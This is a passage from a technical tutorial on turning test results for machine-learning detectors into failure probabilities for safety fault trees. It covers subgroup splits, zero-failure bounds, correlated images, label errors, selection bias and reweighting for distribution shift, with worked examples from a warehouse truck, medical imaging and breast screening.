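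Splitting the error rate also matters if the mix of conditions in the field differs from the mix in the test, or if the consequences of an error differ between classes. In Dublin the tool missed 2 of the 9 clots in the large central arteries, which leaves 9 misses among the 23 clots in smaller arteries. Doctors disagree about how dangerous the smaller clots are, so a tree for serious harm should probably keep the two groups apart. Both missed central clots looked old, so O'Herlihy and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% (7 of 7) for fresh central clots. An analyst should be wary of entering a failure probability of zero on that basis, because seven cases are very few and the researchers set the two misses aside only after looking at them.

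### Subgroups that nobody labelled

An analyst can split error rates only by conditions that somebody has recorded. If 2% of the truck's obstacles are crouching people, and the network misses 60% of those and 0.8% of everything else, its overall miss rate is about 0.02. Without a label for crouching, the test results don't show the high miss rate for crouching people.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, looked for such groups in medical images. They trained one network to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and another to recognise malignant skin lesions. An algorithm sorted the test images into 15 groups by their appearance and the network's own output, without using the diagnoses. On the X-rays, accuracy was around 90% in most groups, but the algorithm repeatedly found groups below 60%. Splitting the same images by 20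 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group with accuracy that low.

Their most striking result is a group of 738 skin lesions, 17 of them malignant, on which the network had an accuracy of 5%. The network was wrong on about 700 of these lesions, but at most 17 of those errors can be missed cancers, and the rest are false alarms. The algorithm gave the network's output a large weight on this task, so it probably just gathered the benign lesions that the network had flagged as malignant. The accuracy doesn't show how many of the 17 cancers the network missed, which is the number needed in a fault tree for missed cancers. The low accuracy on the X-ray groups could likewise come from missed diagnoses or from false alarms.

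Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, grouped skin lesions by appearance only. They measured the network's performance on each group by its AUC, the probability that the network gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one. The AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, across the six groups that contained malignant lesions. The groups matched the patients' age and sex only weakly. These AUCs can show an analyst which groups to count misses in first, but they are not miss rates, because they do not depend on the score at which the tool raises an alert.

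Training methods designed to protect weak groups reduce the gap in accuracy but don't close it. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on three kinds of medical image. On photographs of the retina, the best combination had a balanced accuracy of 86.0%, with 79.0% accuracy in the worst group. On skin lesions, the figures were 74.5% and 49.4%. The calculation left out groups below a minimum size, and some of those may have had even lower accuracy.

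Once an algorithm has found a weak group, a person has to look at the images and work out what they have in common. A group described as "crouching person" can become a basic event, because a safety analyst can count crouching people in a warehouse. If no description fits, the algorithm of Bissoto and colleagues can still sort unlabelled images from the field, which gives the group's frequency there.

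### Fewer examples for every estimate

Each split leaves fewer errors for each estimate. The 32 clots in Dublin split into 7, 9 and 16 by contrast phase. One more miss among the seven early arterial clots would have raised their miss rate from 29% to 43%, about the same as in the venous phase, so the counts are too small to show that the phases differ. Splitting each phase again into central and peripheral clots would leave about five per group. At the hospital's pace of seven early arterial clots in four months, collecting 100 would take almost five years.

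Analysts often respond by dropping small groups or merging them into a category such as "other", as *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes. Both choices are dangerous in a fault tree, because a dropped group gets no basic event and a merged group's error rate is averaged with those of easier groups. Software can drop groups almost unnoticed, for example through the minimum group size that users can set in *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing performance across groups. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), a minimum of 100 cases left the table of combined groups mostly empty. If small groups are kept, tests on them may be unreliable. In the simulations of *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), standard tests for a difference between two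 models became reasonably reliable only at about 200 cases per group.

Two methods can improve estimates for small groups. The 2024 study fits a regression that estimates each group's performance partly from the results of the others, and it reports usable estimates for groups of fewer than 25 cases. In safety work, this may hide a problem specific to one group by pulling its estimate towards the better results of the rest. The 2023 study generates synthetic test cases, and its estimates for small groups were closer to the true values than estimates from the real test data alone. But it used tabular records, and a synthetic image of a crouching mechanic may lack whatever makes a real one hard to see.

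Collecting more positive cases is often the simplest solution. A miss rate depends only on cases where the target is present, so a hospital can add old scans with known clots to the test without adding thousands of clean ones. It must then estimate the prevalence from ordinary, unselected scans. The added scans must also resemble those in daily use. O'Herlihy and colleagues point out that published tests of clot detectors often use selected collections with many scans made specifically to find clots, which are easier to read.

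### Rare cases with few or no examples

If one obstacle in 1,000 is of a certain type, a random test set of 1,000 obstacles has a 37% chance of containing none. It takes about 3,000 obstacles to have a 95% chance of at least one. The coupon collector's problem generalizes this calculation to the number of random draws needed to get every type at least once. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses it to estimate how much driving data is needed to see every known type of traffic scenario. Even then, one example of a type is too few to estimate its miss rate.

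Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, use the same problem to look for types of obstacle that a network never recognises. Their fault tree for a driverless freight train has a basic event for these recognition failures, separate from hardware faults and from fog or snow. They propose to work out mathematically which families of images the network classifies as obstacles, and then to draw random obstacle images until each family has appeared at least once. If many of the images fit no family, the developers retrain the network and start again. The method can only find gaps that the image collection covers, so it can't reveal that the network fails to recognise fallen trees if the collection has no images of them.

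For conditions that are known but barely tested, *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate count for every combination of conditions, such as rain, wind and time of day. With its usual settings, k failures in n cases give an estimated failure probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(n + 2). Two failures in 100 cases give 0.029 with an uncertainty of 0.02. An untested condition gets 0.5 by convention, with an uncertainty of 1 to show that the value was not measured. The overall figure weights each combination by how often it is likely to occur.

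An analyst can also assume that the network always misses a rare kind of obstacle and check how much this raises the collision probability. Suppose that one obstacle in 10,000 is a hanging chain and that no test image shows one. If the network misses every chain and the scanner misses chains as rarely as other obstacles, chains add 0.0001 × 1 × 0.001, or one in ten million, to the truck's collision probability of 0.00003. This is small enough that the analyst can keep the miss rate of 1 without collecting images of chains. If the scanner can't detect chains either, they add 0.0001, more than three times the probability from the rest of the tree. The scanner is therefore the first thing to test, and if it misses chains, the warehouse can take them down.

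## What a test set of a given size can show

Suppose the truck's developers test the network on 400 obstacles and it misses four, an observed miss rate of 1.0%. Another 400 obstacles from the same warehouse might easily give two misses or six. The result is therefore compatible with a range of true miss rates, whose width depends mainly on the number of obstacles tested.

### Intervals for a counted miss rate

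If the cases are independent, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution, and the exact 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from 0.27% to 2.54%. At the lower rate, only 2.5% of such tests would give four or more misses, and at the upper rate, only 2.5% would give four or fewer.

The 95% describes the method. If many teams tested their networks this way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate for their network. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warns in its training slides against reading the confidence level as the probability that a particular interval contains the true rate, because that rate is a fixed, unknown number.

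How much a ninefold range matters depends on the tree. With the scanner as backup and the brakes as before, the probability of a collision is 0.000013 at the lower end and 0.000035 at the upper end, less than a threefold difference. Without the scanner, the probability of a collision varies almost ninefold.

If the network misses none of the 400, the observed rate is zero and only an upper limit makes sense. A network with miss rate p gets n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the p at which this probability falls to 0.05:

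(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 400, the solution is 0.0075, or 0.75%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The limit is therefore about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for n above 30 to surgeons who had seen no adverse events. For smaller n, solving the equation is safer. The Dublin tool found all seven fresh central clots, so the equation gives an upper limit of 35% on its miss rate for such clots, while the shortcut gives 43%.

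By the same rule, developers need 3/0.0001, or about 30,000, independent cases without a miss to support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. One miss raises the requirement to about 47,000. A network whose true miss rate is 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-case test, and a network with a tenth of that miss rate still fails it about a quarter of the time. Pai's target of 2 in 10,000 per runway sign requires about 15,000 signs without a miss, each seen on a separate approach.

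### Hoeffding's bound and why it needs more data

Pai sizes his test differently. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that the test error lies further than a tolerance ε from the true error:

P(|true error − test error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

He sets ε to 0.012, half the margin between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the tolerable 0.124, and allows a probability of 0.001 that the difference exceeds ε. Solving for n gives ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 independent samples.

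Pai calls this number pessimistic and mentions the normal approximation to the binomial as an alternative. That approximation gives

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / ε²

where z is 3.29, the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds, in one direction or the other, with probability 0.001. With p = 0.1, the result is about 6,800 samples, a quarter of Pai's figure.

Most of the difference comes from the variance. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any score between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution, so it has to allow for the most variable case, a network that is wrong half the time. The variance is then 0.25, against 0.09 at a miss rate of 0.1, which multiplies the required sample size by 2.8. The remaining factor of 1.4 arises because the inequality overstates how often large deviations occur.

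For rare failures, the Hoeffding bound requires far more test cases than the binomial method. If a test set shows no errors, showing with 95% confidence that the true error is at most 0.0001 takes about 150 million cases with a one-sided Hoeffding bound and 30,000 with the binomial method. Hoeffding's sample size grows with the square of 1/ε, where ε is the margin above the observed error, because the inequality does not account for the low variance of rare failures. The Hoeffding bound is useful for graded scores, where the binomial formula does not apply. Misses are a simple count, so an analyst filling in a fault tree has little reason to use the Hoeffding bound.

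### Images that are not independent

All these sample sizes assume independent cases. *Sampling Strategies for Efficient Training of Deep Learning Object Detection Algorithms* (2025) describes video of a robot gripper at 30 frames a second. Successive frames were so alike that the researchers skipped frames to build their evaluation set. Thirty nearly identical frames of one pallet provide roughly as much evidence as a single frame, even though they add thirty rows to the results.

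The intra-cluster correlation ρ measures the problem. Here it is the correlation between the network's errors on two images of the same group, such as one recording. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the network is right or wrong on the whole group together. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of human ratings of AI systems, uses the standard formula for the variance of an average over n observations from one group:

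variance = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where σ² is the variance of a single observation. The n images are thus worth only n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, their effective sample size. With ρ = 0.1, 100 frames of one recording count as nine, and however long the camera runs, they never count as more than ten.

In Pai's example, the aircraft takes 12 images of each sign, so 26,393 images could come from 2,200 signs. If ρ is 0.5, the 12 images of a sign are equivalent to about 1.8 independent images, and the whole set is equivalent to about 4,100. Reaching 26,393 effective images would then take about 14,300 signs.

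An analyst can often avoid estimating ρ by resampling. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) draws whole test videos at random with replacement, 10,000 times, recalculates the score for each draw and takes the interval from the spread of the scores. This keeps the frames of a video together, so their similarity widens the interval as it should. Resampling fails when the network has made no errors, because every draw then gives zero. In that case, it is more cautious to count recordings instead of frames. If 30,000 frames without a miss come from 30 recordings, and the network tends to fail on whole recordings, the upper limit is close to 10% instead of 0.01%.

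Similar images can also come from different recordings. *Video-Index* (2026) measured how varied the questions in video benchmarks are, comparing both footage and wording, and found that a typical draw of 200 items was as varied as 32 distinct ones. Similar items do not always fail together, so 32 shouldn't be used directly as n in the binomial formula. But the result does suggest that the number of files in a test set is a poor guide to n.

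### Wrong labels

If 1% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect network has a measured error of 1%. Testing on more images makes this estimate more precise but does not lower it. Label error therefore limits how low a failure probability a test can demonstrate.

Above the floor, label errors can bias the measured error up or down. Suppose a two-class network is wrong on 2% of images and 1% of the labels are wrong. If these mistakes are unrelated, the measured error is 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%. But if the network has learned the labellers' mistakes from its training data and is wrong on every mislabelled image, its answers on those images count as correct and the measured error is 1%.

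Label errors are common even in famous test sets. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used sets, including 6% in ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report that trained annotators labeled all 50,000 again from scratch, and that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Yet the new labels raise the measured accuracy of conventionally trained networks by at most 1.2%, because some apparent errors become right answers, some apparent successes become errors, and the two largely cancel. A small change in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the original labels were good.

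Guo (2026) found in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that all 66 conventionally trained networks studied failed on the same 1,892 ImageNet images. Of those images with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, against 11.1% in the whole set. CIFAR-10, a cleaner set of small pictures in ten classes, has about 0.8% wrong labels, judged by the majority vote of some 50 people per image. At that rate, 30,000 test cases would contain about 240 wrong labels, so a perfect network could appear to fail 240 times in a test that allows no failures.

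Checking 240 images by hand takes an afternoon, so analysts should always recheck apparent misses. But rechecking the misses alone can only lower the measured error rate, because it doesn't find real errors hidden by wrong labels. Analysts should therefore also recheck a random sample of the apparent successes.

For detectors, the most common label error is an object that nobody marked. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues re-annotated four widely used datasets, including the road-scene datasets KITTI and Cityscapes (*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, 2026). Experts then checked a sample of images and counted the visible objects missing from each set of labels.

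| Dataset | Objects missing from the original labels | Missing after re-annotation |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The KITTI figure is so high partly because the experts also counted objects in regions that the dataset's makers had deliberately excluded from scoring. Many of the unlabeled objects are small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only clear objects at least 40 pixels tall, the unlabeled ones amounted to 2.4% to 7.3% of the original labels.

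The miss rate excludes unmarked objects, which are probably harder to detect than average. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 1,000 marked objects, a rate of 2%. If the labels omit 11.1% of the visible objects, as in Cityscapes, the images contain another 125. If the detector misses half of those, its true miss rate is 7.3%. Whether the difference matters for the fault tree depends on the size and distance of the objects, which is another reason to define the failure event before counting misses.

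### Choosing the best of several versions

In the Section 1 example, twenty versions of a network each have a true error of 2%, and the best has a measured error of about 1.2% on 1,000 validation images. The standard deviation of the measured error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points, and the lowest of twenty independent results is on average nearly 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, which gives 1.2%. With 100 versions, the best version's measured error is about 1.0%, and with twenty versions and 10,000 images it is about 1.7%.

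An ordinary confidence limit gives no protection here. For 12 errors in 1,000, the 95% upper limit is 1.9%, just under the true rate. If the developers fixed all twenty versions in advance, they can correct for this by dividing the allowed 5% by twenty and calculating a 99.75% limit, which is about 2.5%. The correction no longer works if they use each result to decide what to try next.

Validation error is a worse source for a fault tree than test error. Developers choose the model that does best on the validation set, so its validation error is usually too low. If they use a test set only once, after all choices are final, the test error may be too high or too low by chance. Researchers often blur this distinction in published results. The official ImageNet test labels are not public, so researchers report results on the validation set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara,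 Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that some well-known programs call that set "test" in their output.

Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure this bias in practice. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared the model that scored best on the validation set with the one that scored best on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller set of sentence pairs. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, the same model scored best on both sets.

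That is far less than the twenty-version example suggests, mainly because real versions of a network differ in quality and make many of the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) makes the same point about the whole field. It also reports that when researchers collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell, but the models that did better on the old images still did better on the new ones. The fall seems to come mostly from differences between the old and new images. Hardt, Recht, Schmidt and four colleagues compared the public rankings in over a hundred Kaggle contests with the final rankings, which are based on data used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

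These findings are reassuring about which model is best, but less so about the size of the error, which a fault tree needs. An inflation of 0.1 percentage points is trivial against a CIFAR-10 error of 5%, but it is ten times a target of 1 in 10,000. Fregonara and colleagues also tested only a single round of random search, in which no one adapted to earlier results. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites work showing that having many classes makes it harder to overfit to a test set, but a detector with two answers lacks that protection.

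Detailed feedback may raise the risk of overfitting to a reused test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions designed to exploit the published scores. When the benchmark revealed only new records in the overall score, the attack opened a gap of about 4 percentage points between the reused test data and fresh data. The gap was about 8 points when the benchmark revealed per-task scores for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development, without a deliberate attack. But safety teams want separate miss rates for glass, crouching people and dim light, and developers who see all of these after every version get this more detailed kind of feedback. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a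 textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each to a validation set after use.

### What to enter in the tree

The analyst still has to assign a probability to the basic event. For four misses in 400 test cases, the obvious choice is the observed rate, 0.01. This estimate is unbiased, which suits a fault tree because the tree estimates how often the top event will happen on average.

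With no misses, the observed share is useless. Sandia's slides point out that it is zero after two trials and zero after a million. They use the 50% upper limit instead, about 0.7/n. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n), which approximates the value with the smallest worst-case expected error. Another option is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution over possible miss rates before the test, updates it on the results and takes the mean. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, the mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2), the estimate that Herd and colleagues use. For no misses in 400, the choices are:

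| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Observed share | 0 |
| Quigley and colleagues, 2/(5n) | 0.0010 |
| 50% upper limit | 0.0017 |
| Bayesian mean, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.0025 |
| 95% upper limit | 0.0075 |

The 95% limit suits a requirement on a single component, where the developer has to show that the miss rate is below a target. It also answers someone who asks how bad the network could be. Inside a larger tree, however, its pessimism compounds when probabilities are combined, as Quigley and colleagues note. If two independent detectors each pass 400 cases, multiplying their limits gives 0.000056, nine times the product of the Bayesian means. The limit also makes whatever has had the least testing look worse. In one of Quigley and colleagues' examples, a hospital introduced an X-ray check on feeding tubes and had no complications in 125 cases. The upper limit is 0.024, six times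 the old complication rate of 0.004.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give a case where using the upper limit on an error rate understates a risk. A screening programme had tested about 13,000 newborns without a false alarm when Smith's daughter became the first to test positive for a rare disorder. Using the upper limit, 3/13,000, as the false alarm rate gives a 1.8% chance that the child is ill. Using 1/14,000, the mean of the distribution they had assessed with medical experts, gives 5.3%. In an AND/OR tree, upper limits cannot understate the top event's probability in this way, because raising a basic event's probability never lowers the top event's. They can still mislead an analyst who uses the tree to decide which component to improve first.

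Winkler and colleagues would keep the whole distribution, as nuclear analysts do. A course from Idaho National Laboratory teaches analysts to draw a value for every basic event from its distribution, calculate the top event's probability, and repeat many times, which gives a distribution for that probability as well. Keeping the distribution matters when one uncertain rate appears twice in a tree. If two events share the rate from the 400-case test and are independent once that rate is known, the average probability that both occur is about twice the square of the mean rate, because draws with a high rate contribute more to the average.

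The weak point of a Bayesian estimate is its prior. Winkler and colleagues show that after 167 trials without an event, priors that statisticians regard as neutral give 95% limits from nearly zero to 1.8%. For a diesel generator, an analyst can base the prior on industry records. In a worked example from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, one failure to start in 75 demands gives a raw estimate of 0.013, but a prior based on the industry average of 0.005 lowers the estimate to 0.0074. A new network has no such record, so the analyst should state the prior and try at least one other. Field data can later update the distribution.

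The sensible default is to enter the distribution, or its mean if the software doesn't accept distributions, and then recalculate with the 95% limit. For the truck with its scanner, a network that passes 400 cases gives a collision probability of 0.0000125 with the mean and 0.0000175 with the limit. The brakes account for most of both, so a larger test of the network would hardly change the answer. Without the scanner, using the limit instead of the mean triples the result, and the developers need to test the network on more obstacles.

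## Correcting for a test set that does not match the field

A test on 400 obstacles estimates the miss rate for the mix of obstacles and conditions in that test. If the truck works in a different mix, the analyst can often correct the estimate using records of the truck's working conditions, without running the network again.

### Weighting each condition by its frequency

An operational profile is the relative frequency of each kind of demand in the field. The idea comes from software engineering. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define it as a probability distribution over a system's inputs that represents how often each occurs in actual operation. If the analyst sorts the demands into conditions, such as day and night, then

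field error = Σ f(c) × e(c)

where f(c) is the share of field demands in condition c, e(c) is the network's error rate in that condition, and the sum runs over all conditions. This is the failure probability from Section 1, with groups of images in place of single images.

Suppose the truck also works in an open yard. In the test set, 90% of obstacles appear in the daytime, when the miss rate is 1%, and 10% appear at night, when it is 8%. The overall test miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.08, or 1.7%. If the truck meets half of its obstacles at night, the field miss rate is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.08, or 4.5%. An analyst who enters 0.017 in the fault tree understates the probability of a miss by a factor of 2.6.

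The frequencies are usually easier to collect than the error rates, because nobody has to label images. Here the truck's clock and its count of obstacles are enough. If the frequencies are uncertain, the analyst can apply the formula to a range of values. A night share between 30% and 60% gives a field rate between 3.1% and 5.2%.

Reweighting does not make up for having too few test examples of a condition. If the test had 1,000 obstacles, only 100 were at night, and the 8% miss rate at night is based on just eight misses. The corrected estimate has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, against 0.4 for the uncorrected one. With 500 obstacles by day and 500 by night, it would be 0.6 points. Developers who expect to reweight should therefore include more obstacles from the conditions where the network often fails, even if those conditions are rare in use.

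Some test sets deliberately include difficult cases. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, recommend collecting inputs that are likely to expose defects. When they did this for a stop-sign recogniser and a network that finds railway tracks in images, measured performance fell in both cases. Such a test helps developers improve a network, but its raw error rate probably overestimates the failure probability needed for a fault tree.

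Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often they cause failures. He cites an old study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each showed up only once in some 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that shows up every five years prevents 0.2. An analyst can still use results from a fault-finding test if the sampling plan records how much more often each kind of case appears in the test than in use, because reweighting the results then removes the bias.

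### One language model, three task mixes

An average over a test set always implies a profile, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested language models on two sets of reading questions. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, got 90.9% right on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90.0% and 84.0%. They then varied the share of RACE-H questions. Applying the formula to the raw scores gives these error rates:

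| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

Changing only the mix of questions more than triples GPT-4o's error but raises Sonnet 4.5's by less than half, because Sonnet 4.5's two scores are close together. The profile therefore matters most for a network that performs unevenly. It can also change which network has the lower error, since GPT-4o does if fewer than about 3% of the questions come from RACE-H.

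None of these mixes describes real users. The 51.7% is RACE-H's share of the questions in the two sets combined, and the other two shares are assumed values that show how much the result depends on the mix.

### Conditions with no test data

Now suppose that 5% of the truck's obstacles appear in snow, that the rest are still split evenly between day and night, and that the test contains no snow. Day and night together contribute 0.95 × 0.045, or 4.3%. Snow contributes 0.05 times an unknown miss rate between 0 and 1. The field rate is therefore between 4.3% and 9.3%, and no statistical method can narrow that range without data on snow.

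Entering 4.5% would assume that snow is no harder than the average of day and night. Herd and colleagues' convention of assigning 0.5 to an untested condition would give 6.8%, which is a placeholder rather than an estimate. The cautious entry is 9.3%. If the network detects 60 independent obstacles in a snow test without a miss, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate in snow is 4.9%, and the cautious entry falls to 4.5%. The warehouse could also keep the truck indoors when it snows, which removes snow from the profile.

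Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish gaps like this one from inputs the system was not designed to handle. Their example is a network that reads traffic signs for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the car's operating domain (the conditions it was designed for), while a rare European sign lies inside the domain but may hardly appear in the training images. An analyst should give the rare sign its own term in the weighted sum, with an error of 1 if the network has not been tested on it. Leaving the domain is better treated as a separate basic event, because a different safeguard, such as a restriction on where the car can drive, has to prevent it.

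### Breast scans from four makers

In British NHS breast screening, two specialists read each woman's X-rays. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second specialist with a Google AI tool on past images of 45,602 women from two London centres. Pairs of readers then settled the disputed cases, as in ordinary screening. Screening with the tool found 49.2% of the cancers, against 48.0% with two human readers. Both figures are low because the count includes cancers that came to light up to 39 months later.

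Only 0.9% of the images used to train the tool came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of the machines in the national programme. Siemens images included only 35 cancers, and the process with the tool found two fewer of them than the human process, a difference of −5.7 percentage points (95% interval −14.3 to 0). Warren and colleagues found the same pattern before the disputed cases went to the pairs of readers.

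The women in the study also had a different mix of machines from the programme as a whole:

| Maker | Women in the study | Machines in the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 94.3% | 52% |
| GE | 0.6% | 31% |
| Siemens | 5.1% | 16% |
| Fuji | none | 1% |

The tool's overall advantage of 1.2 points is nine cancers out of 723. Without the Siemens cases, it is 11 out of 688, or 1.6 points, nearly all of it on Hologic images. Weighting the Hologic and Siemens results by each maker's share of the programme's machines reduces the advantage to about zero. This estimate is rough because it depends partly on two cancers, and a maker's share of machines may differ from its share of women.

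GE machines are a larger gap in the evidence than Siemens machines, although the study reports a figure for Siemens. It included 271 women with GE images, about four of whom would be expected to have cancer, but GE supplies almost a third of the programme's machines. A centre that uses only Hologic machines can apply the study's result with some confidence, but one that uses GE machines has little relevant test data, as with the truck in snow.

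### Which differences reweighting can repair

Distribution shift means that the inputs or labels in the test set differ from those in the field. Whether reweighting can correct for it depends on what has changed.

In covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a network that learned from daytime images and then works at night. Let p_test(x) and p_field(x) be the probabilities of input x in the test and in the field, and let e(x) mark the network's errors with a 1, as in Section 1. Then

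field error = Σ e(x) × p_field(x) = Σ e(x) × w(x) × p_test(x), where w(x) = p_field(x) / p_test(x)

The analyst multiplies each test result by its weight w(x) and averages the products, a method called importance weighting. It works only if every kind of field input also occurs in the test. If the test contains no night images, the weight for night images is undefined because its denominator is zero.

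*Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines label shift as a change in how often each label occurs while the distribution of inputs for each label stays fixed. If the Dublin clot detector moved to a clinic where clots are ten times as common, its miss rate of 34% and false alarm rate of 0.14% would stay the same under label shift. Its test error would rise from 0.39% to 2.7%. A fault tree with separate events for "clot present" and "tool misses the clot" would need a new value only for "clot present".

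The analyst can often find the new class frequency without labels, because

share of alerts = prevalence × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

If the truck's network has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and it reports an obstacle in 22% of the field images, then 20% of those images contain an obstacle. This calculation goes wrong if the miss rate has changed too. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) addresses the same estimation problem for networks that output a probability for each of several classes.

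Third, the appearance of the inputs may change. Hodge and colleagues mention cameras that start producing blurred images and mountings that wear and vibrate more. Warren and colleagues cite evidence that an X-ray machine maker's software upgrade changed an AI tool's performance. A blurred image of a pallet is formally covariate shift, since the right answer is still "pallet". But if the test set has no blurred images, there are no results for them to reweight, and the error rates for day and night no longer apply.

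An analyst who mistakes a change in appearance for a change in frequency can make the estimate worse. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, showed this with a program that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will leave. They changed the data in two ways that both made customers look less active. In the first, they increased the share of customers who really were less active. In the second, they set the recorded activity of a random half of the customers to zero, as a failed database connection might. They then estimated the program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, without using the new labels. The table gives the average error of each estimate:

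| Change in the data | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed connection | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one and keeps the old label, so it assumes that the records have changed but the customers have not. Each method did well when its assumption was true and worse than no correction when it was false. When both changes occurred, assuming no change gave the smallest error.

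The truck's analyst could face the same problem if the field images become darker. Reweighting by brightness is right if the truck is working more night shifts. But if dust has settled on the lens, reweighting treats dusty daytime images as night images, and the two may have quite different miss rates. The analyst may not be able to tell the cause from the images alone. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

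Leest and colleagues propose using records of the system to find out what changed, then reproducing that change on data with known labels. For the truck, a technician could put a dusty cover over the lens, photograph the test obstacles again and measure the miss rate. Dust then becomes one more condition, weighted by the share of obstacles the truck meets while its lens is dusty.

### Dividing the input space into cells

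Day and night are broad conditions, and the error rate can vary a great deal within each. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, take the division as far as it will go. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same right answer. To set the size, they measure the smallest distance between two data points with different labels and make the cells narrower than that.
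2. Estimate how often a field input falls in each cell. They use kernel density estimation, which replaces each data point with a small smooth bump and adds the bumps up. The data for this step need no labels.
3. Draw random inputs within each cell and count the share that the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency and add the products.

The result is the weighted sum from the start of this section, with thousands of cells in place of day and night. In the main example, each input is a point in a 1 × 1 square, and the network sorts the points into two classes. The closest points of different classes are 0.004013 apart, so the cells are 0.004 wide, making 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. The estimated failure probability is 0.49%, while the ordinary test error is 1.8%.

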